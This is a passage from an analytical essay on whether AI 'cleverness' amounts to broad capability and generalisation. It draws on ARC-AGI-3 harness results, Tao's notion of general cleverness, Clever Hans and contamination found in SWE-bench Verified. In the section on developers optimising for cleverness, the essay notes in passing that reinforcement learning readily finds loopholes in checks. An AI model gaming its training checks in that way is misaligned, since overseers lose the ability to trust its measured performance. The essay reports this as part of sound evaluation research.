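A game can take hundreds of moves, and a reasoning model may work through a long chain of thought before each one. With the Standard harness, the model's only memory of earlier moves is the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for the model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

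The choice of harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Across settings from no extended reasoning to the maximum, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with OpenAI's Provider Adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

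OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the test conditions understated what its models could do. The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on simple games. The model's score tripled when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

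ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, which it regards as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should succeed even with this harness. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it.

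OpenAI seems to be right that the Standard harness understates what these models can learn. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and a test that removes this memory from a model measures its note-taking as well as its ability to learn. According to the Foundation, the adapter also contains no hints about the games, so Astra worked out for itself whatever it learned about their rules.

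Other harnesses are built with knowledge of the games. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one other game, but the model stayed at 0.0% in another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses don't carry over reliably to unseen games, and that reading the grids was not the models' problem. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disputes the second conclusion and argues that the scores depend more on perception than on planning. If so, some of the early failures had little to do with generalisation.

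Results on the public games are even weaker evidence. The Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The software project Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the project's own harness, but does not state which games it used, so that figure adds little.

However, the harness cannot explain most of the rise since March, because the best score went from 0.50% to 81.2% under roughly the same minimal conditions. Retained reasoning would not have brought the older models close to Astra either. TNW reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. If OpenAI's two settings had tripled that score too, Sol would have reached about 23%, compared with Astra's 99.9% in a similar set-up. The headline comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, which TNW admits it also printed, exaggerates the difference between the models, but most of that difference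 is real.

### Better generalisation or more practice

The models may have improved because they generalise better, or because their developers trained them on similar games. The second explanation is less plausible for the private games than it was for the grid puzzles. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, so practice on imitations of the public games should help less. The risk that the private games leaked is small, although the half used to test commercial models passes through the companies' servers.

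Still, a developer could have generated thousands of varied games without instructions and trained a model to explore them. The private games might then be fairly ordinary examples of a type the model knew well. The Foundation lists this as a form of overfitting that it wants to discount, but nobody outside the companies can check for it without knowing what went into the training. The scores show high skill, but Chollet's formula divides skill by experience, and we do not know how much experience the models had.

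Faisal reports that the winning system in the Foundation's contest scored 72.56% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games. Contest systems have to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours, so they are far smaller than Astra. They are also built for the benchmark, and their developers' knowledge of it counts among the systems' priors. A system on modest hardware can evidently do well on unseen games when its designers know what kind of game to expect.

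ARC Prize calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. That seems a fair reading. Astra worked out the unexplained rules of private games, which is more than local generalisation unless its training was very close to the test. On Chollet's scale this would be broad generalisation, across one category of small turn-based games. Extreme generalisation would require success on tasks of an entirely different kind, which a benchmark with a single format can't test.

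### Whether efficiency improved

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency, so a rise in accuracy alone would be limited evidence of intelligence. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the games came out, expressed hope that counting actions would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between humans and AI. The Foundation expected people to remain more efficient, even in games that an AI could eventually solve.

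With the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. According to the Foundation, the leading models now show an almost binary pattern, in which a model that has grasped the mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. In a statement OpenAI published, the Foundation's Greg Kamradt called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

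Astra was, however, far more expensive than the human testers. Its 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The Foundation paid its testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

Counting actions measures only the experience a player gains during the game. People also bring a lifetime of experience and whatever evolution supplied, while Astra brings its training, which includes far more text than anyone could read and perhaps a great many games. Chollet's definition counts all the relevant parts of this. So although it is well established that Astra learns a new game in fewer moves than most people, we do not know whether it turns its total experience into skill more efficiently than earlier models did, let alone than people do.

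### From new problems to clever solutions

Even a perfect measure of generalisation would not show whether people are responding to generalisation when they call a solution clever. The ARC benchmarks are not well suited to settling this, because their designers chose tasks that ordinary people can manage. Few people would call filling in closed outlines ingenious, however new the task is to the model.

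The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 limits the credit for some ingenious solutions. The designers imagine a level that takes people 20 actions and an AI that finishes it in 2 by discovering an exploit. An observer might well consider that the cleverest move in the game. But the scoring rule caps the AI's efficiency at 1.15 times the human baseline, so the exploit earns no more than a routine solution in 17 actions. The designers have a good reason for the cap, since one freak level could otherwise distort the average, but it means the score measures reliable learning and gives little weight to isolated brilliant moves.

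The replays of Astra's games contain something closer to apparent cleverness. The model invented a shorthand for its notes, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" records a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. When it had a programming environment, it wrote its own software for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. The Foundation's reviewers had seen similar notes from other models but singled out Astra's for their precision. A defender of the generalisation view can reasonably point out that the model that showed this inventiveness also handled new games best.

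One example of cleverness and generalisation going together is weak evidence, especially as Astra also had the highest general capability of any model at the time. Separating the capability view from the generalisation view requires models that match in capability but differ in generalisation. Two of the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, may be such a pair. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that they match on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but that Fable leads by 81.2% to 70.3% on the Standard harness. If judges who didn't know which model was which consistently found Fable's solutions cleverer, that would favour the generalisation view, while finding no difference would favour the capability view. However, Astra scores 100% when it can keep its reasoning, so the gap may instead reflect how well each model takes notes.

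Faisal reports that the Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in early 2027, aimed at an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not only the application of known ones. This suggests that the Foundation's researchers think something is still missing. Someone who thinks that cleverness is generalisation can treat invention as generalisation to even less familiar problems. But that reply would fail if a system could master any new game or puzzle and still never have an original idea. Cleverness would then require something more than generalisation.

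## The view that cleverness is a further property

People who think cleverness is more than capability and generalisation disagree about what the extra part is. Some think it lies in how a system reaches a solution, so it matters whether the system understood the problem or made thousands of guesses. Others think it is insight or creativity, which they regard as more than competence. In the notation C = f(G, O) + r, both groups expect the residual r to be greater than zero.

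### Tao's "general cleverness"

In December 2025 Tao published a definition of cleverness in AI on Mathstodon, a social media server for mathematicians. He doubted that current tools could lead to genuine artificial general intelligence, but thought that something weaker but still valuable, "artificial general cleverness", was becoming a reality. He defined general cleverness as "the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems via somewhat ad hoc means".

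The first half of the definition requires range. A pocket calculator does long divisions that hardly anyone could do mentally, but it does only arithmetic, so it isn't generally clever. The problems also have to be complex, which rules out a system that answers easy questions on every subject.

An ad hoc method suits the case at hand and doesn't follow from a general understanding of the subject. Dwarkesh Patel's *Terence Tao*, a podcast interview from March 2026, gives an example, although Tao mentions it in another connection. Researchers wanted to know how often scientists read the papers they cite. Citations often contain typos, so they measured how often the same typo passed from one reference list to another, and used this to estimate how many authors had copied a reference without checking it. Tao calls this a clever trick, and it works very well for this question but for few others.

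Tao allows the means of solving a problem to be random. A language model normally picks each word at random, with likelier words picked more often, so it may approach the same problem differently on a second attempt. He also allows brute force, in which a computer works through a huge number of possibilities. In the interview he cites the four colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians proved it by having a computer check a very large number of cases, and nobody has yet found an elegant proof.

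The means may also be unreliable or impossible to interpret, and they may even come from similar tricks in the training data. Even if the teacher's model took the argument about eliminated players from a puzzle book, its answer could still be an example of general cleverness.

Tao adds that such methods can succeed on a growing range of tasks, particularly when strict checking removes wrong answers and unpromising approaches. In mathematics the checker can be a program such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. Tao told Patel that in systematic studies, AI tools solved perhaps 1% or 2% of the open problems they attempted. At that rate, a tool that attempted 600 problems would solve 6 to 12. A checker saves a mathematician from having to look for these among hundreds of plausible but faulty proofs. The tool looks far more impressive when she sees only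 the proofs that work.

Tao compares the result to a magic trick that amazes an audience. Once people learn how the magician did it, their awe may disappear or turn into respect for the technique. Apparent cleverness is likewise an observer's impression, which may not last once someone explains how the system produced the result. The explanation does not change the system's ability, which is what Tao's definition of cleverness describes.

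Tao also claims that cleverness and intelligence are somewhat correlated in people but much less so in AI tools, which developers often optimise for cleverness. He doesn't explain the correlation in people, but one likely reason is that people can't try ten thousand approaches to a problem. Someone who finds an ingenious solution has usually understood enough to avoid most of the dead ends, so the solution is evidence of understanding. A computer with a good checker can try many approaches and discard the failures, so it can find a solution with less understanding. This makes Tao's claim plausible, but he presents no measurements of either correlation.

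### How the definition fits the reduction

Tao's definition is surprisingly compatible with the reduction, given that Tao distinguishes cleverness from intelligence. The ability to solve broad classes of complex problems is close to general capability. A system that reuses a trick from its training data on a familiar problem needs no out-of-distribution generalisation. A system could therefore be generally clever in Tao's sense with a high G and an O of zero. That possibility contradicts the view that cleverness is generalisation but fits the view that it is broad capability.

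Only the phrase "ad hoc means" refers to something that a score could miss. If the system with a handful of ideas and the one with thousands of special tricks solve exactly the same problems, familiar and unfamiliar, they have the same G and O, but only the one with the tricks is clever by Tao's definition. That would be a rather strange residual, because Tao would presumably regard the system with few ideas as better. He thinks that current tools lack intelligence, and he uses "cleverness" for what they have instead. Evidence that a system can be clever without being intelligent therefore does not show that cleverness is separate from capability.

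The low success rates that Tao accepts create a more practical difficulty. Suppose one system solves 2% of a set of very hard problems and another solves 0.5%. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 0.1, the gap between them is about 14 points, or roughly a year's progress at the recent rate. But a benchmark with 50 such problems would barely show this gap, because the first system would solve only one problem on average and would solve none about 36% of the time. If its rare successes are the solutions that people find clever, observers could notice a difference that the capability score misses. A defender of the reduction can fairly reply that a larger set of hard problems would reveal the gap, so the difference is still one of capability, which the benchmark is too small to measure.

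### Jumping and climbing

Patel asked Tao for an example of intelligence that is not just cleverness. Tao described two mathematicians discussing a problem that neither can solve. One suggests an approach, and they test it and find that it fails. They modify it and try again, gradually learning which ideas work and which don't, until they see a way forward. According to Tao, AI tools can imitate this a little, but they mostly rely on repeated trial and error.

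He illustrates the difference with robots hopping around a mountain range in the dark. They can jump two metres, higher than any person, so they reach the top of the lowest walls. But they can't jump part of the way up a cliff, hold on, pull others up and jump again from there.

Suppose a proof has ten steps, with ten plausible options for each. A system that can check only complete proofs may have to try 10¹⁰ (ten billion) combinations. A system that can recognise each correct step when it finds it also uses trial and error, but it needs at most 10 × 10 = 100 attempts because it keeps its partial progress.

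The example also suggests that a measure of general capability would pick up much of the difference between cleverness and what Tao calls intelligence, if it included enough long problems. The system that keeps its progress will solve problems with long proofs, while the other will run out of time. Their scores will be close only on tests made up of short problems.

Tao attributes part of the problem to memory. When a session ends, the model forgets what it did and has gained no skills for related problems, though the work may become a tiny fraction of the next model's training data. This criticism was stronger in March than it is now. The software that GPT-6 Astra kept extending as it played ARC-AGI-3's maze with guards is cumulative progress, though only within a single game.

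The interview also helps explain why developers might optimise for cleverness. Lean can check a finished proof automatically, which makes proofs convenient for training. Nothing comparable can check whether a strategy is promising or a conjecture plausible, so mathematicians must rely on expert judgement and the test of time. Tao would like a partly formal language for such judgements, but calls this more of a wish than a plan. The language would have to be hard to cheat, because reinforcement learning is very good at finding loopholes.

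### What Tao has said since

Tao's estimate of what AI can do has risen considerably. In *Terence Tao*, an article on OpenAI's forum, Nicholson (2026) recalls that in September 2024 Tao compared working with one model to advising a mediocre graduate student. By March 2026 Tao thought that AI in mathematics and theoretical physics "saves more time than it wastes". But he still told Patel that fully autonomous attempts were not the right approach to the most famous open problems. He could imagine people solving one with extremely powerful AI tools.

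Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports OpenAI's announcement on 8 September that 10,000 autonomous agents, directed by its mathematicians, had resolved a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao published a declaration he had signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories write that language models have improved so dramatically that they can solve major open problems in many fields. Tao's October lecture slides, *Math 2.0* (2026), describe AI performance as "extremely jagged", meaning astounding on some tasks and inadequate on others, and add that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even with massive computation.

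These statements differ in emphasis from Tao's remarks in December and March, which described what AI systems lack, though none withdraws the distinction between cleverness and intelligence. The declaration, which doesn't mention cleverness, is mainly about what mathematicians stand to lose. Its signatories treat solving problems as a proxy for conceptual understanding, and fear that a flood of solutions will leave people understanding less. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises a similar warning that Tao posted on 3 September. He imagined a company using enormous computing power to solve a famous problem while keeping the search private, so that mathematics would gain almost nothing from the solution. His warning would apply even if the company's system were intelligent by any standard.

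Tao's comments on another result from 2026 suggest that brute force cannot explain everything these systems find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, he writes that the polynomial an AI system used to refute the conjecture looks "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". This is consistent with his definition of general cleverness, which permits brute force but doesn't require it. But the comparison with a jumping robot explains less if AI systems more often find things that no blind search could reach.

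### Whether the route matters

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that cleverness lies in how people do things. His example is a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy person might, but does it on purpose, after much rehearsal and at exactly the right moment. Ryle says the spectators admire the tumbling itself, not a second performance hidden in the clown's head.

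Ryle argued against the idea that an action is clever because a clever thought came before it. People can also think well or badly, so if a clever joke required a clever plan, making that plan cleverly would require another plan, and so on without end. At some point a person must do something cleverly without an extra mental act to make it clever.

Ryle distinguishes cleverness from luck by looking at more of what a person does. A single bullseye proves little about a marksman, so we consider his other shots, his explanations when he misses and the advice he gives to others. Ryle also contrasts habit, in which a person repeats what he did before, with intelligent practice, in which he learns from each performance and adjusts the next. Tao makes nearly the same contrast when he complains that models forget their work at the end of a session.

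Ryle gives less support to the view that cleverness is a further property than his emphasis on manner might suggest. The difference between the clown and the clumsy man would soon show if we asked both to fall again, more slowly or in a smaller room. If the manner of an action always shows up in what someone can do on other occasions, a wide enough range of tests will capture it. The clown's cleverness would then be a matter of capability and generalisation, although nobody could establish this from a single fall.

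Block's imaginary machine, which selects its replies from a list of every sensible hour-long conversation, directly challenges the view that cleverness is just broad capability. If Block is right that the machine isn't intelligent, then how a system produces its behaviour matters even when no hour-long conversation can reveal it.

The list would be too long to build. If the person has 100 sensible things to type at each turn and the conversation lasts 50 turns, the list must cover 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block does not regard this as a problem, because he wants to show that intelligent behaviour and intelligence are different concepts. For that, the machine only has to be logically possible, even if it could never be built.

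In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber replies that a complete list would be too large to fit inside the universe. Any real machine that holds long, sensible conversations with someone who is free to say anything must therefore have a much more compact way of producing its replies, so its behaviour is evidence about its processing. Shieber can accept Block's conclusion about the concepts and still defend conversation as a test of real machines.

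Shieber's argument seems right about complete lists, but it doesn't rule out partial ones. A language model can't store an answer to every possible question, though it could easily store the answers to thousands of popular riddles. The riddle experiment suggests that such recall accounts for some correct answers. A test can exclude it only if the questions are too varied or too new for anyone to have prepared the answers.

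Trial and error doesn't rule out cleverness either, at least when people use it. Patel suggested to Tao that the astronomer Johannes Kepler resembled a "high-temperature LLM", meaning a language model set to choose unlikely words more often. Kepler first tried to explain the sizes of the planets' orbits by fitting cubes and other regular solids between them. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's measurements showed that this theory was off by about 10%. Kepler worked for years before discovering that the orbits were ellipses. Tao calls this work "incredibly clever", but points out that Kepler tried many ideas that failed and needed Brahe's exceptionally precise data to reject them.

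The outcome also affects how people judge the method. Kepler found his third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, by fitting a curve to about six data points. Tao thinks Kepler was lucky to reach the right answer from so few. The astronomer Johann Bode later fitted a different curve to the planets' distances. His rule correctly predicted the distances of Uranus and Ceres but was badly wrong about Neptune, and Tao dismisses it as a numerical fluke. The two men used similar methods on similar data. If we think Kepler's law was the cleverer discovery, that is partly because it turned out to be true.

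People do care how a system reaches an answer, but most differences in method also affect how well the system performs. Searching blindly takes longer than searching with a plan, and a borrowed trick fails when someone changes the problem. The view that cleverness is just broad capability and generalisation is threatened only if observers value some feature of the method that doesn't affect performance.

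The tournament puzzle comes close to such a case, because the teacher admires only one of two correct methods. A defender of the reduction could ask models for the shortest correct argument and count success as a capability. This is reasonable if the task is part of the measure from the start, but not if the defender adds a new task whenever observers admire something.

### Insight and brute force

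Some puzzles make the difference between insight and brute force easy to see. In one, two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A computer could try every arrangement. The insight is that every domino covers one black and one white square, while the two missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. The same two-line argument applies to a board with a million squares on each side.

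*Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) studies language models with brainteasers written as long stories. Many have a short solution that depends on a creative idea and a longer one that depends on checking possibilities. Besides checking final answers, the researchers examined how well models turned a story into a precise mathematical problem and solved it, whether they could correct their own work when shown a reference solution, and how they used hints. In many cases the models found the creative solution, but in others they used brute force even though a shorter, more creative solution existed.

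The study is useful because it assesses correctness and method separately. If two models solved the same puzzles but one used insight far more often, they would be good candidates for the test of matched systems. The study found that the same models sometimes use insight and sometimes brute force, but this does not show that such a pair exists.

Well-known brainteasers and their solutions circulate widely, so an apparent insight may be memorised. A model's written solution may also differ from the way it reached the answer. It could try many possibilities in its hidden reasoning and then present only the elegant argument, as mathematicians do in nearly every paper. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and the balance between insight and brute force may have changed a good deal since then. A stronger test would use new puzzles, record the full reasoning and compare models with the same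 success rate.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A pupil who works out the chessboard argument is creative in the first sense, even though the argument is old. Contamination makes this distinction hard to apply to a language model, since a literature search can often show that an idea is new to the world but not that it is new to the model.

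Boden also describes three ways of producing new ideas. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image or an analogy between two sciences. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an established set of rules, such as a style of painting or a branch of chemistry. Transformational creativity changes those rules, so people can have ideas that were previously impossible. Mathematicians did this when they gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed new geometries.

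Tao's account of AI in the March interview fits these categories quite well. He said that the typical open problem solved by AI had received little attention and needed only one obscure technique combined with another result in the literature, which is combinational creativity. He said the tools were also getting very good at trying all the standard techniques on a problem, often with fewer mistakes than people make, which is a systematic form of exploration. But he explained that in papers for the top journals, existing methods typically deal with about 80% of a problem, and the author has to invent a new technique for the rest. He had not yet seen AI tools do this. When the standard methods failed, the tools offered more or less random suggestions, and following them up often wasted more time than it saved.

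A new technique doesn't necessarily change the rules of a field, so the missing step is not always transformational in Boden's sense, though it is in some of Tao's historical examples. Tao observes that progress often comes from dropping an assumption. People rejected the idea of a moving Earth partly because they assumed that objects naturally remain at rest. Darwin had to give up the assumption that species do not change.

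Combinational and exploratory creativity cause few problems for the reduction, because both should improve with general capability. A system that knows many techniques has more to combine, and one that makes few mistakes can explore further. Applying a technique in a field where nobody has used it may also require generalisation. Transformational creativity is harder to accommodate. A benchmark has fixed tasks and fixed scoring, so it can't easily reward a system for replacing the question or the standard of success.

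A new theory may even score worse on accuracy at first than the one it replaces. Tao notes that Copernicus's system, with the Sun at the centre, was simpler than Ptolemy's but predicted the planets' positions less accurately. Ptolemy's followers had spent more than a thousand years improving theirs, and the new system became more accurate only when Kepler introduced elliptical orbits. Tao concludes that nobody can objectively grade a scientific achievement without knowing both its past and its future.

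This is a good argument that current scores for G and O miss some kinds of creativity. It is a weaker argument for a residual in apparent cleverness, because apparent cleverness depends on what competent observers think when they see a solution. If they fail to recognise a transformational idea, C is low too, and there is no residual to explain. A residual would appear only if observers recognised the idea's ingenuity long before any test could reward it. Some astronomers may have reacted this way to Copernicus, but a few historical cases can't show how often it happens.

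### Creativity scores and general capability

If creativity is separate from competence, scores on creativity tests should not simply follow scores on general benchmarks. *LiveIdeaBench*, which Ruan and colleagues first released in December 2024, provides some evidence that they don't. A model receives a single scientific keyword and proposes research ideas, which other language models rate for qualities such as originality and feasibility. Across more than 40 models, general benchmarks predicted the results poorly. Some models with much lower general scores produced ideas that the judges rated about as highly as those of the leading models.

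The result is what someone who believes in a residual would expect, but noise could also produce it. Two measures correlate less when either is unreliable. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B),

where a reliability of 1 means that a measure contains no random error. Suppose the true correlation between creativity and capability is 0.8. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.9 and the creativity ratings only 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.36, or 0.48. Someone who ignored the noise would conclude that most of the variation in creativity had nothing to do with capability. These numbers are invented, but ratings of originality are notoriously hard to make reliable.

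Another concern is that the judges are language models, which may not find the same ideas original as experts do. The test also asks for research proposals rather than solutions, so nobody has to show that an idea works. An ingenious plan for an impossible experiment might be rated highly for originality, whereas a solution that fails rarely counts as clever. The low correlation is therefore evidence that producing novel proposals is a partly separate skill, but not strong evidence about finding ingenious solutions that are also correct.

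## The view that the appearance of cleverness misleads

According to the fourth view, much of the cleverness people see in AI systems would disappear if they knew more about the training data and the failed attempts. In the notation C = f(G, O) + r, its supporters also expect the residual r to be greater than zero, but they attribute it to mistakes that observers regularly make and see no need to assume a further ability in the system.

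### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse called Hans performed for visitors in a Berlin courtyard. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot, and appeared to add and multiply, spell words, name the weekday of a given date and pick out the note that spoiled a chord.

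A trick seemed unlikely because Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away, and an experienced circus manager could find none of the signals that trainers use. In September a commission of thirteen men reported that nobody was signalling to Hans on purpose. Many people concluded that he could think. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist on the commission, explains in his introduction to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) that the commission had not tried to answer whether Hans could think.

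Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, tested Hans that October and November. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked for the sum, which neither man knew. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated the tests knowing the answers, Hans got 29 of 31 right. When Hans was shown numbers on placards, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% if no person present could see it.

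Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner, and he needed his eyes to do it. In tests with large blinders, he got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements. Hans failed when they held still, and anyone who made the movements on purpose could get him to tap any number.

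The questioners didn't know they were doing this. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's part and tapped while other people thought of a number. He could tell when to stop from their head movements, which seldom reached a millimetre and which they didn't notice making.

So many honest people believed in Hans because they looked for a cheat and there wasn't one. Each sincere questioner unknowingly supplied the answers, so more demonstrations by trustworthy people added no evidence. A poor control could even strengthen the mistaken belief. Von Osten at first provided blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had seen past them. Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, which made it look as if Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

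### Shortcuts

Hans relied on a shortcut, a cue that lets a test-taker answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a machine example in the Quanta Magazine podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). An AI system did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but it could still answer them when researchers withheld the diagrams. It had apparently picked up an association between words in the questions and the correct answers.

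The diagram test reverses the logic of the test with blinders. Pfungst took away the suspected cue, and Hans failed. In the diagram test, the researchers took away information needed to solve the problems properly, and the system still succeeded. If it scored 60% with the diagrams and 55% without them, the 60% would be very little evidence that it could read diagrams. It might still be able to read them, using a diagram when it has one and guessing only when it doesn't. Mitchell names neither the system nor the study, so her example illustrates the method but doesn't show how common the problem is.

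### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is easier to document. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public software projects. In each task, a model gets a description of a real problem and the code from before programmers fixed the problem. Hidden tests then check the model's changes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

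One reason apparent cleverness can mislead is that models had seen some of the test tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original programmers' solution or the exact wording of the problem. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini reproduced details of a solution, including line numbers, when given only the task's identification code.

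The other reason is that many of the tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). These 82 tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, one test requires a function name that the description never mentions, so it rejects correct solutions that use another name.

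Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, while exposure in training makes them look better. Exposure can also help a model pass a faulty test, because the model can reproduce a name from the original solution that the test requires but the task description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an option called "edit_only", which was not in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added this option. Someone who saw only the finished code might have thought the model had made an inspired guess.

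OpenAI concludes that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure to it. The evidence does not fully support this, because the audit does not estimate how many points exposure added, and a model that memorised a solution may also have been able to work it out. The audit does show that models from three companies had been exposed to some of the answers. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labelled "Flawed".

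Contamination could also produce a correlation between apparent cleverness and measured capability, because memorised solutions can both impress observers and raise benchmark scores.

### Fluent text

People also tend to assume that fluent text has thought behind it. Researchers call this the Eliza effect, after Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that a language model can write a beautiful, coherent short story but often fails in strange ways when asked questions about it. Readers don't expect this, because a person who could write the story could also answer the questions.

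Mitchell thinks that understanding has many dimensions and that a model can have some of them without the others, so she does not conclude that language models understand nothing. She gives no figures for how often models fail in this way.

### Mitchell's six principles

Psychologists who study animals and infants have long had to work without their subjects' help. Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluation*, point out that researchers can't simply ask an animal whether it understands a concept. A language model will answer such a question, but its answer may be just more fluent text. In Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture from 2025, she argues that AI researchers should borrow the methods of these psychologists. She advises them to

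1. watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in animals and machines;
2. doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and run control experiments that could reveal another explanation;
3. vary the test items to see whether the system still succeeds;
4. investigate how the system gets its answers;
5. distinguish what a system can do from what it happens to do on a test;
6. analyse failures and publish negative results.

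The variations can be small. In one example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, researchers took an arithmetic problem about kiwis and added the irrelevant remark that five of them were smaller than average.

Psychologists can spend years on control experiments. In 2007 researchers showed infants a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down, and almost all the infants later reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful individuals. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When this group made the climber bounce in the other scenes instead, infants preferred the character that pushed it down. The original team's lead researcher challenged these results in 2015, and in 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant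 preference for the helper. Mitchell says that such exchanges are rare in AI research.

Because ability differs from test performance, a low score can also lead people to dismiss a system unfairly. The psychologist Jean Piaget saw that infants under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists have argued that younger infants do know this, but may forget about the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to reach it. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness may be a similar case, since Astra did far better when it could keep its reasoning between moves.

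### How the grid puzzles would change

Investigating how systems get their answers would change the scoring of the ARC grid puzzles. In the puzzle about coloured outlines, the intended rule is to fill the unbroken ones. An unbroken outline one cell thick, with its cells joined edge to edge, always has an even number of cells, and removing one cell makes the number odd. A solver could therefore count the cells and fill every outline with an even number. This solver gets full marks without checking whether any outline is closed if all the gaps are one cell wide, but it fails if a gap is two cells wide.

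To detect such cases, Mitchell and her colleagues asked for the rule as well as the grid. They tested o3, two other reasoning models and a group of people on ConceptARC, a simpler set of grid puzzles that each focus on one concept. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. If a model and a person each got 80 of 100 grids right, they would have the same usual score, but counting only the grids with the intended rule would give the model about 56 and the person about 72.

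A model may not have used the rule it states. But Mitchell points out that the models' rules almost always matched their grids, including the wrong ones, which is reasonable evidence that the models did use them. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may state the intended rule more often.

Accuracy scores could also understate the models' ability. When the researchers supplied pictures instead of numbers, the models sometimes produced the correct rule but the wrong grid, for instance because they got its dimensions wrong.

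### How far the debunking goes

People use shortcuts too. Mitchell describes a student who memorises a textbook solution without understanding the principle behind it, and we would not infer from this that people can't reason. Likewise, a single shortcut doesn't prove that a system has no real ability, but it still undermines the test result. If a student has memorised the exam, we can learn very little about her understanding from her mark, even if many other students have done the same.

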